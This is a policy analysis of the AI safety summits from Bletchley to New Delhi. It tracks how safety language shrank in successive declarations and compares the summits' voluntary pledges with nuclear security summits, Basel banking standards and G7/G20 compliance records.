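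| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | No earlier edition | Governments commissioned it at Bletchley |
| Company frameworks | Three companies' policies | A deadline and a longer list of companies |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's 2021 proposal | Nothing visible |
| EU code of practice | The Act's provision for codes | Some content, by way of company frameworks |
| California and New York laws | Company frameworks from 2023 | Wider adoption of the practice they require |
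| UN panel and Global Dialogue | The advisory body and talks on the compact | Little |

### A control input or only talk?

The most optimistic account of agenda-setting is in the policy paper that describes Bouverot's plans. It argues that the summits help governments share evidence, give them a "hook" for announcements, and let them harmonise national rules and make agreements with companies. Such agreements could grow more explicit over time and become common standards, comparable to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another benefit it describes is the "high-level and productive participation from China", which many other forums on frontier AI lack.

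The summit memo, which has 30 authors, also argues that the summits gave safety teams inside the companies more power. This is plausible, because a safety team that wants staff and computing time has a better argument when the chief executive has promised two governments a framework by February. The memo offers no data for this, although organisers of the earlier summits were consulted for it. If the memo is right, an agenda item can change a company's priorities before any government has made a rule.

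Sceptics can point to Bletchley, where four major developers agreed to let the UK's institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Two years later, participants at the workshop with the Swiss were still asking for a public register of summit commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each. Without one, governments that want to know what happened to an agenda item have to rely on groups such as METR and the Midas Project.

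Both sides have a point, and the difference between the company frameworks and the ministers' thresholds shows roughly where agenda-setting works. The frameworks had named companies, a date and three existing examples to copy. The threshold plan also had a date, but no government was responsible for it and there was nothing to copy. An agenda like the first can get people to act if they are already half willing. It did not get Mistral or the Chinese companies to act, and it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause when competition made the pause hard to keep.

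The summits also did not control how agendas became law. California and New York did not take part in the Seoul summit. The US government took part and signed everything, but Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussions about safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

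## Why did safety language shrink at Paris, and what followed at New Delhi?

Safety language shrank at Paris mainly because the French hosts wanted a summit about investment and putting AI to use, a direction they had chosen before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The change of government in Washington better explains why the US refused to sign the Paris text. It may also explain why the New Delhi text, which the US endorsed a year later, leaves out governance and human rights as well as safety.

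### Counting the words

The counts below come from the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul texts reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Digital Watch's copy of the Paris Statement, and the copy of the New Delhi Declaration from the Embassy of India in Belgrade. They cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, footnotes and lists of signatories. "Safe" and "safety" are one category, as are "risk", "risks" and "risk-based". "Safeguard" is excluded. The figures in brackets are uses per thousand words.

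| Text | Words (approx.) | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" | "Catastrophic" | "Voluntary" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 15 (13.2) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) | 0 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 682 | 12 (17.6) | 4 (5.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1,771 | 25 (14.1) | 22 (12.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 793 | 6 (7.6) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 1 (1.3) |
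| New Delhi, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (11.2) |

Word totals vary slightly depending on how hyphens and numbering are counted. For instance, Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* gives 799 words for Paris, but this makes no real difference to the rates. The Seoul leaders' row excludes their annex, which is entirely about safety science.

At Paris, the word "safety" appeared at a little over half its Bletchley rate, and "risk" at less than a tenth. The fall in "risk" probably matters more, because a government can use "safe" simply as praise, while naming a risk usually means specifying what might go wrong.

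The Paris text also has less on safety than its six uses of "safe" or "safety" might suggest. Two come from the phrase "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears twice. A third is in a list of questions for a "global reflection", alongside gender equality and intellectual property. The other three are in the one paragraph on safety that the drafters kept, where the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety" and commend the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the Seoul summit for advancing cooperation on AI safety.

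That paragraph is mostly about the past. Its only promises are to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency, and the first of these is the only place the statement uses the word "risk". Internet companies also use "trust and safety" for the teams that handle fraud and abusive posts, so the phrase may have meant something different in Paris from what "safety" meant at Bletchley. Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to information integrity in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, but warned that the signatories had committed to no concrete measures.

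The Paris and New Delhi declarations named fewer hazards than the earlier ones, as well as using less safety language. At Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and unintended problems of control. The Seoul ministers named chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The Paris signatories named information integrity. The New Delhi endorsers call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects", but give no example of such an aspect.

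### Had the drift begun at Seoul?

Of the summit declarations, only Bletchley's uses the word "catastrophic", in saying that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul ministers used "severe" instead, eight times, but this was hardly a retreat, because they were more specific than the Bletchley governments about what would make a risk severe.

The drift more likely began with the Seoul leaders' text, which uses "risk" at a rate nearly two-thirds lower than Bletchley's. It uses "safety" at the highest rate in the series, but five of the twelve uses are in the set phrases "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or "safe, innovative and inclusive". Five more are in names and titles, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the safety institutes and a UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Once leaders had described safety as one of three interrelated goals,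 a later host could give more weight to the other two without contradicting anything the leaders had signed.

The agenda widened at Seoul, and safety language became more specific in one text and less specific in the other. Safety language then shrank sharply between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025.

### What the drafters removed

Several drafts of the Paris text became public, and they show roughly when the safety content went.

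| Date | Version | What it contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 December 2024 | Draft that MLex reported on | A new global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the network of safety institutes |
| Undated | Early draft that MLex quoted | "Clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul |
| 30 January 2025 | Leaked draft | The final safety paragraph, in which signatories only "note" those commitments |
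| 7 February 2025 | Draft for EU member states | The same safety paragraph |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Adopted text | The same safety paragraph |

*Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) describes the December draft, whose writers expected an international consensus on how to govern AI. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) describes an early draft that included a promise of monitoring. The two drafts may be the same document. The reference to the safety institutes' work also disappeared before adoption.

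Losing the promise of monitoring matters more than any of the word counts. The promise would have begun to supply the check that the declarations and the companies' Seoul commitments lack, and anyone could have asked the next host for the results. However, the quoted sentence doesn't specify who would do the monitoring or what would happen to a company that had done nothing.

The drafters had cut the safety language by 30 January, ten days after Trump took office. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces the draft of that date, and its safety paragraph is word for word the final one. Because the early draft has no date, nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the cut came in those ten days or in the weeks before. The Council of the European Union records that the text changed in response to feedback from EU member states, but not what they asked for.

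Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the drafters had also scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. The claim to have worked on a "mapping" of AI governance appears in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, but the leaked draft from a week earlier already has the wording that replaced it. Either the drafters added the claim and then removed it, or two versions were circulating at once.

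There is less to compare for New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft of 10 February 2026 that contains neither "safety" nor "risk". The version the Council circulated three days later differs from the adopted text only in minor wording. The 10 February draft is labelled "revised", so an earlier version existed. If that version had any safety language, the drafters removed it more than a week before the summit.

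### Two refusals for different reasons

The US and the UK declined to sign the Paris text. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The text contains no regulation, so his objection doesn't quite explain the US refusal. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the US reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems.

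Britain objected for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on the harder questions of national security. Before the refusal was official, The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders' declaration* (2025) mentioned reports that the UK would not sign after the US had raised concerns about the wording. The prime minister's spokesman told reporters only that the UK would sign what was in its national interests.

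The British reason is at least consistent with what some safety specialists were saying. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, read the leaked draft and found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing of AI systems. He told Transformer that signing such a text wouldn't be in the new US administration's interests, and that the UK should then "strongly consider" declining as well. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague. A refusal to sign the Paris Statement is therefore poor evidence that a government opposed safety language, since a government could also refuse because it wanted more of it.

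Neither government publicly complained that the text had too much about safety. By the time they refused, there was very little of it left.

### Reactions, and two new names

Most researchers and campaigners who commented were disappointed. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said the summit's agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025). Nick Moës of The Future Society called the draft's energy observatory an "important step forward" but asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

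The AI labs were divided. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, economic change and keeping democracies in the lead. An OpenAI executive described the main contest as "democratic AI versus autocratic AI", meaning the US against China, and the company said Europe would have to overhaul its rules before getting investment in AI infrastructure.

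France called the summit a diplomatic and economic success in the Council of the EU's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), a note it sent to other EU governments that May. It credited a Business Day for the economic success. Some European officials were less pleased, and told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits so that governments could concentrate on commitments they had already made in the UN and elsewhere.

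Days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rumours at the summit suggested that the American institute would do the same, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only the British name still refers to a danger, and the British institute went on testing frontier models after the change. China announced its own counterpart around the time of the Paris summit, though CSIS notes that it works differently from the British and American institutes.

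### Four explanations for Paris

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) points to new leadership in Washington and Brussels, and to other governments, including China's, that were focused on AI for economic growth at home. The change of US government fits the timing but explains the edits poorly. Drafters trying to keep the US would have removed the words it disliked, but "inclusive" and "sustainable" stayed in the title and throughout the text, while the promise to monitor company commitments was dropped.

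The plan for a different kind of summit also predates the new administration. The Seoul leaders were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before the US election. In the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note from 26 November, France began its rationale with the huge opportunities AI offers for growth, innovation and access to knowledge.

Safety language may have shrunk at Paris partly because the hosts wanted investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments at the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced her own investment plan and promised to cut red tape. Within hours the Commission dropped its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. Hosts with these aims have reason to avoid talking about catastrophe in front of investors.

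Investment may also help explain why the promise of monitoring was dropped. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, was among the companies that missed the deadline for their safety frameworks, so monitoring would have drawn attention to a French company's failure at a summit meant to promote French AI. The link is circumstantial, and no report says that Mistral's missed deadline influenced the drafters. However, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Some of them presented their frameworks in hotels around the city, at events that RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes as hastily organised.

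**Doubts about extreme risk.** Shortly before the summit, Anne Bouverot, who led it for France, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and claimed there was "no evidence" for them. The first full International AI Safety Report came out a week before the summit, where RUSI says it was discussed in a back room. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, that it was "very, very long" and that she had read the first 100 of 400 pages.

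Doubt about extreme risk explains why "catastrophic" stayed out of the Paris text, but it doesn't explain why so little replaced it. An analysis carried by eTrade for all, an online platform on digital trade, called the change "a leap forward" because governments had moved from speculative long-term risks to immediate and tangible ones. If that fully explained the change, the text should contain firm promises about present harms, but it has only observatories on energy and jobs and the promise on information integrity. RUSI also found discussion of current harms "notably muted", and Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRI told MLex that the summit had ignored harms to people and the environment.

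The UK capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part in Paris. CSIS concludes that the larger attendance made consensus much harder. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't explain why the safety language in particular shrank. No account of the negotiations identifies a government that asked to remove the safety clauses.

The second and third explanations seem strongest for Paris, since both predate the change of president and concern the people who controlled the drafting. The first probably made it easier to retreat from safety language, and it explains why the United States refused to sign.

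### The US and the UK sign at New Delhi

A year later the US and the UK both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. They are numbers 85 and 86 on the embassy's list of 89 endorsers, which also includes China, Russia and Iran. (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from an Indian information portal, has a later total of 91.)

The US held to its position on governance in New Delhi, where Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also reports that the US signed a separate declaration with India the same day that promised an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

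The UK's signature is harder to reconcile with its refusal to sign at Paris. It said then that the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text doesn't contain the word "governance" and has nothing on national security beyond general remarks about secure AI systems, so it was worse by the UK's stated standard. Perhaps the government saw no harm in endorsing a text that doesn't claim to settle governance, or perhaps the reason it gave in 2025 wasn't the main one.

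Safety came up in New Delhi outside the declaration. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for making human safety central to AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The summit also produced two new voluntary commitments, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, whose Seoul equivalent was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

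### Was breadth bought with content?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the wide endorsement, "especially from the US", showed that the industry approved of the agenda.

The word counts appear to support the general claim, but they can't separate the effect of the number of endorsers from the effects of date and host. The rate for "safety" falls with each increase in endorsers, from 17.6 per thousand words with 11 endorsers to 14.1 with 28, 13.2 with 29, 7.6 with about 60, and zero with 88 or more. However, there are only five texts, and the three with the fewest endorsers are also the three oldest and the three from summits that the UK hosted or co-chaired. Among those three, the rate for "risk" rises with the number of endorsers.

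The list of signatories also weakens the claim. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Nearly all the governments that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 therefore endorsed a text in 2026 that doesn't contain the word "risk". They may have accepted a weaker text to accommodate the newcomers, but a smaller group could still have signed a stronger one alongside it, as the leaders did at Seoul.

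A trade of content for breadth would need three things: a clause in a draft, a government that objected to it, and its removal followed by that government's signature. Paris offers only parts of this:

- The drafters removed the promise to monitor company commitments, but there is no known objector.
- The US reportedly objected to the language on inclusivity and the environment, but the drafters kept it and the US stayed out.

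Cutting safety language did not persuade the US or the UK to sign the Paris text. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 signed at Paris, fewer than at New Delhi.

The New Delhi outcome does look like a trade, although over different words. The Paris text uses "sustainable" and "governance" five times each, "inclusive" four times, "human rights" three times and "diversity" twice, and none of these appears in the New Delhi text. Most of them match the reported American objections. The New Delhi text still covers energy, but in terms of efficiency and affordability. It also describes almost every initiative as "voluntary", so signing it entails almost no obligation.

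Still, no public draft shows anyone removing those words, and the Indian hosts may simply have written the text they wanted. If there was a trade, the hosts probably gave up language on governance and rights in 2026. Most of the safety language had already disappeared a year earlier, and its removal is not known to have gained any signatures. Kak's point about industry also seems too narrow. A simpler explanation for why Washington, Beijing, Moscow and Tehran all accepted the text is that it requires nothing of them.

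### How much one break can tell

The break at Paris showed that a host can drop a subject within nine months with very little difficulty. No government had to withdraw from the Seoul text, give notice or explain itself. By contrast, a state leaving a treaty usually has to announce it, which warns the others.

A single break isn't enough to estimate how often such breaks happen, though. If one engine fails after 500 hours, an airline learns that such engines can fail by then, but not how long they usually last. The New Delhi summit adds less evidence than it seems to, because India had co-chaired the Paris summit and the same US administration was in office for both, so the two cases aren't independent.

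The declarations are also an imperfect guide to actual safety work. The Seoul text promised risk thresholds that nobody produced, so a controller relying on the declarations alone would have been too optimistic about the state of AI safety in 2024. The same controller would have been too pessimistic in 2025, because the network of institutes went on testing after the Paris drafters left it out of their text, and several companies published their frameworks around the time of the summit.

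The decline in safety language is not necessarily permanent. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi signatories revoked the Bletchley Declaration, which New Zealand joined as late as October 2024, and six national leaders signed a new text on AI safety in Paris in November 2026. These events fit the explanation that each text reflects its host and the year's events at least as well as they fit a steady decline, and four summits are too few to tell which explanation is right.

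## How long do voluntary summit pledges last in other fields?

In other fields, voluntary pledges have lasted longest where a permanent body kept checking on them. Banking supervisors still follow international standards that are not legally binding, although many have adopted the latest ones years late. At the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, governments pledged to protect or give up dangerous material. They kept many of these promises, but the effort slowed within two years of the last summit. American compliance with one set of G7 promises fell by 20 percentage points around the time the presidency changed in January 2025.

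### Why governments choose soft texts

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) gives the standard account of the difference between hard and soft law. In this account, an agreement can be hard in three ways: it can create a legal obligation, use precise wording, and delegate its interpretation and application to a third party, such as a court. Soft law falls short on at least one of these, so an agreement can be soft in one way and hard in another. For example, a bank capital standard can contain hundreds of exact rules that no government is legally obliged to adopt.

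Governments often have good reasons to choose the soft version, and all of them apply to frontier AI. A soft text takes less time to negotiate, leaves governments more control over their own policy, and lets those with different interests sign the same document. It is also easier to change if it turns out to be wrong, which matters most when nobody yet knows how serious a problem is.

Soft agreements sometimes become binding, for example when governments write them into national law or turn them into a treaty. Abbott and Snidal don't treat this as inevitable, because governments may be happy to leave an agreement soft.

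### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders from 53 countries took part in the meetings, which were held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Each summit adopted a communiqué by consensus, as the AI summits do, but most of the specific promises came from two other kinds of pledge. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) describes both in detail.

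A "house gift" was a single government's promise about its own facilities, laws or material, such as a pledge to convert a research reactor to uranium that is useless for weapons. A "gift basket", used from 2012, was a joint promise by governments that wanted to go further than the communiqué. In one basket, 36 countries pledged to put the intent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's voluntary security guidance into their national regulations. Countries that disliked an idea could stay out without blocking it.

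Governments then reported on their progress at the next summit. All 53 participants issued at least one report, and nearly all reported at every summit they attended. Governments had rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, so the reports cover different things and are hard to compare.

This routine gave each pledge an owner and a rough deadline. The only penalty was the embarrassment of arriving at the next summit with nothing to report, which seems to have been enough for many pledges. Cann (2012), in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, found that governments had completed about 80% of their 2010 pledges by February 2012, including the removal of all highly enriched uranium from Chile. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that governments completed over three-quarters of the roughly 260 national commitments from the first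 three summits.

These percentages somewhat overstate what the summits achieved, because governments chose their own pledges and, as Cann notes, some had kept theirs before the summit met. Britain, for instance, got credit for ratifying a UN convention on nuclear terrorism in September 2009. The totals also depend on what one counts. The White House counted about 350 national commitments over the four summits, while Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935.

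The physical results are easier to judge, though the figures differ. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits* credits the process with recovering or eliminating more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The UK government says it supported the removal of almost 3,000 kilograms from 27 countries.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them, including Serbia and Ghana, never took part in the summits. So some removals would probably have happened without the summits, through American and other programmes that had been collecting such material for years. The summits may still have sped up the rest.

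### What was left when the summits stopped

The leaders agreed that the 2016 summit would be the last, partly because they were tired of summits. To pass the work on, they approved action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and created a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials that was to meet every year. According to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), the group's tasks included assessing whether governments had kept their summit commitments.

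A week before the summit, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that governments might stop making regular pledges after the handover. It credited those pledges with many of the series' most important results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) found that the handover's action plans contained few steps beyond what the five bodies were already doing.

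Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the Nuclear Security Summits, writes in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that the US tried to move the practice of bringing pledges to the International Atomic Energy Agency's ministerial meetings, mostly without success. Less than two years after the last summit, she found that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". The reasons she gives include disputes over disarmament, resentment among countries that had not been invited, and Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy.

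The pledges that lasted were mostly those that needed no continuing effort. Uranium removed from a country stays out even if political interest fades, and new regulations stay in force until somebody repeals them. An amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, adopted in 2005, gained enough ratifications to take effect in 2016, the year of the last summit. It extended the treaty, which had covered material in international transport, to civil material in domestic storage and use.

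Even so, the treaty route wasn't clearly better than the voluntary one at producing feedback. The original treaty legally required each party to tell the agency about its relevant laws, but Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch ambassador for nuclear security, writes in the same report that only a small portion did. Nearly every summit participant reported voluntarily for as long as its leader had another summit to attend.

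The series is a poor test of whether pledges survive a change of government, because it ended nine months before Obama left office. It does show that the parts that needed continuing attention, such as reporting and new pledges, were the first to weaken once leaders stopped meeting.

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions. Its best-known standards concern capital, the shareholders' money a bank must have to absorb losses before its depositors suffer. A bank with riskier loans needs more capital.

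The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives it no formal authority over any country, and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a standard. But members commit to putting the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to undergoing reviews. They must send senior officials with the authority to commit their institutions, and a permanent secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements keeps the work going between meetings.

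The Basel Committee consults the public on a proposed standard, normally for 90 days, then agrees the final text and a deadline. The standard doesn't bind governments, but each jurisdiction writes it into its own rules, and its supervisors enforce those rules on its banks. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes the same approach in the Committee's early years, when it encouraged members to use whatever authority they had to enact and enforce its guidelines. Countries outside the Committee adopt the standards too, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*.

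The Committee also set up a Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012 to check whether each member adopts the standards on time and whether its rules match the agreed text. It shows adoption on a colour-coded public dashboard and publishes a graded report on each member's rules. In December 2025 the Committee graded the UK's rules on two standards "largely compliant", one notch below the top, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes assessment reports on the implementation of its global standards* (2025). By then it had reviewed every member's rules on capital, liquidity and large exposures, and its schedule of future reviews runs to 2030.

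A weakness of these reviews is that they compare written rules with written standards, much as inspectors at the Dutch chemical plant Leveson describes mostly confirmed that the right documents existed. Carney (2025), writing for American bankers, argues that the reviews should evaluate substance over form and give credit for how strict US regulation already is. His industry has an interest in a better grade for the US, but his point about form is fair. The Committee tries to compensate with separate studies of whether banks in different countries calculate their risks consistently.

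### Where Basel slipped

The final part of Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, was due on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by 30 September 2026 three-quarters of its members had published all the necessary rules and 47% had the standards fully in effect, up from just over 40% a year earlier (Basel Committee, 2025). The Committee now expects nearly all members to finish by the first half of 2027, more than four years late. These figures exclude Russia because its progress has not been updated since September 2021.

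The United States has been slow to adopt its Basel III rules. Regulators proposed them in July 2023, didn't finish them, and made a second full attempt in March 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules.

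The EU then postponed its market risk rules by a year so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage while the US waited, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Delays Key Part of Basel Reforms*. PYMNTS's *European Commission Delays New Banking Rules Until 2027* reports that the EU later postponed them again, to 2027.

The American delay began under Joe Biden and continued under Donald Trump, so it offers some evidence of how a pledge fares when the government changes. The new regulators rewrote the proposal instead of dropping the standard, though they may also have weakened it. In a Risk.net headline, Michael Barr, formerly the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, criticised "downward deviations" in the US rule. His successor, Michelle Bowman, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

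The Basel standards survived a new government that was sceptical of them, but they arrived late and possibly diluted. By contrast, the hosts of the Paris AI summit needed only to leave a subject out of the next text to drop it.

### How often the G7 and G20 keep their promises

Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored compliance with G7 summit commitments since 1996 and with G20 commitments since the first G20 leaders' summit in 2008. They pick a sample of each summit's commitments and look for public evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They then convert the average score S into a percentage:

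P = 50 × (S + 1)

*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that compliance with G20 summit commitments averages 71% over 447 assessments. *G7 France*, a briefing book for the 2026 summit at Évian, reports average compliance of 78% for G7 commitments overall and 74% for digital commitments, which include AI.

These percentages include half credit for partial compliance, so a government that starts work on every promise and completes none scores 50%. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives an average of 70% for the Rio summit, but members fully kept their promises in just under half the cases. Of the 272 individual scores, 135 are for full compliance, 112 for partial compliance and 25 for failure.

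Kirton also lists what goes with higher compliance, drawing on his colleagues' studies of particular subjects. Strongly binding verbs are associated with higher compliance on macroeconomic policy, energy and gender equality. Short deadlines and naming the responsible international organisation are associated with it on climate, and meetings of the relevant ministers on employment, climate, infrastructure and the environment. These are correlations, and governments may use firmer words for things they already mean to do. The list still matches the working test fairly well, since a deadline supplies the "when", and a responsible organisation or a ministerial meeting can supply a check.

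The method has other limits:

- The researchers assessed 13 of the 174 Rio commitments, and 20 of the 148 from the G7's 2025 summit at Kananaskis in Canada. They favour commitments that they can measure and that governments can at least partly meet within a year, which probably raises the scores.
- They credit a government with what it did, whether or not the summit caused it. All G7 members got full marks for enhancing border management, which most of them wanted to do anyway.
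- They score vague promises alongside precise ones. van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give 81% for a sentence in which leaders "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East".

The third limit matters most for AI declarations, because many of their clauses are so loose that the method might score them highly even though they would fail the working test.

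### A change of president in the scores

The Toronto scores are most useful for tracking one government over time. The G7 Research Group published an interim and a final score for the June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, and Trump took office between the two.

| Summit | President at the summit | President when the scoring period ended | US score | Average of all members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
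| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Biden | Biden | 98% | 96% |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 (interim) | Biden | Biden | 95% | Not compared |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 (final) | Biden | Trump | 75% | 92% |
| G20 Rio, 2024 | Biden | Trump | 27% | 70% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Trump | Trump | 73% | 80% |

Between the interim and final assessments of Apulia, the US score fell by 20 points, the EU's stayed level and every other member's rose. The commitments were the same, so the change of US government is the obvious explanation. For Rio, where Biden represented the US two months before leaving office, the US had the lowest score of any member and failed on eight of 13 commitments, including those on biodiversity and health systems.

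The Trump administration helped write the Kananaskis commitments and still scored below average on them, so inherited promises were not its only problem. Because the samples differ from summit to summit, the Apulia comparison is the most reliable.

### Can equals control each other?

A diplomat could reasonably object that a control test is the wrong way to judge a declaration. Governments at a summit cannot give each other orders, and they meet to bring their policies closer together. On this view, a declaration has not failed just because nobody enforces it. Similarly, two railway companies can agree on a timetable for connecting trains even though neither can fine the other.

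But the railways keep to the timetable because both lose passengers if the trains don't meet. Coordination is enough when nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Bank capital rules are different, because a country may attract business by requiring less capital of its banks, which is why the EU watched the American delay so closely. Frontier AI is probably more like bank capital, because a developer may get ahead by testing less. Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

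The members of the Basel Committee can agree on a great deal even though no one is in command. They know who must act, what the standard is, when it is due and who will check. The working test also requires a consequence, which national law provides by letting supervisors penalise banks. Between governments the consequences are weak. A member that falls behind gets a poor public grade, and others may loosen their own rules in response.

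The diplomat is right that a summit can't punish governments. But that doesn't explain why the AI declarations lack names, dates and checks, since equals can agree to those by consent. If the declarations are meant to coordinate governments, there should be examples of things governments did together because of them. The network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report are good examples. The Seoul thresholds would have been another, but nobody wrote them.

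### What the AI summits share with these cases

The table compares the AI summits with the two series that had some way of following up on pledges.

| Feature | Nuclear Security Summits | Basel Committee | AI summits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes specific promises | Single governments and volunteer groups | Every member, to the same standard | Mostly companies |
| Deadline | In effect, the next summit | A fixed date for each standard | The Paris summit, for a few items |
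| Progress reports by governments | Yes, in any format | Yes, on a public dashboard | No regular reports |
| Outside assessment | Non-profits, and optional expert missions | Published reviews with grades | Non-profits, mainly of companies |
| Permanent staff | No | Yes | Not for the summits; institutes have their own |
| Power over the people who run the hazard | National nuclear regulators | Bank supervisors | Varies by country; the summits add none |

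The AI summits most resemble the nuclear security summits. Both depend on leaders' attention, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments worked much like a gift basket, with a group of volunteers promising more than the main text did and delivering by the next summit. But the volunteers were companies. No government committed itself to a comparable list of tasks, and none had to report progress in Paris.

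Governments can also fulfil fewer AI pledges with a single action. A country that ships its last bomb-grade uranium abroad has removed that risk for good. Most AI safety measures, such as testing each new model and reporting each incident, have to continue for as long as developers keep building models. Like bank supervision, they need permanent staff.

The institutes are the closest thing the AI summits have to such staff. They have budgets, technical experts and a network that kept meeting after the Paris summit dropped the subject, and the British and American institutes continued after being renamed. But bank supervisors have the legal authority to make banks follow what they agree in Basel, while the institutes mostly test models that developers choose to show them.

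## What would make a summit declaration work as a control?

A declaration would work as a control if governments wrote into it who must act, what triggers the duty, by when, who receives a report, who checks compliance, and what happens after a failure. They could do this in a political text, without a treaty. But each addition would require them to give up something that vague wording lets them keep. None of the international texts on frontier AI current in late 2026 has all six.

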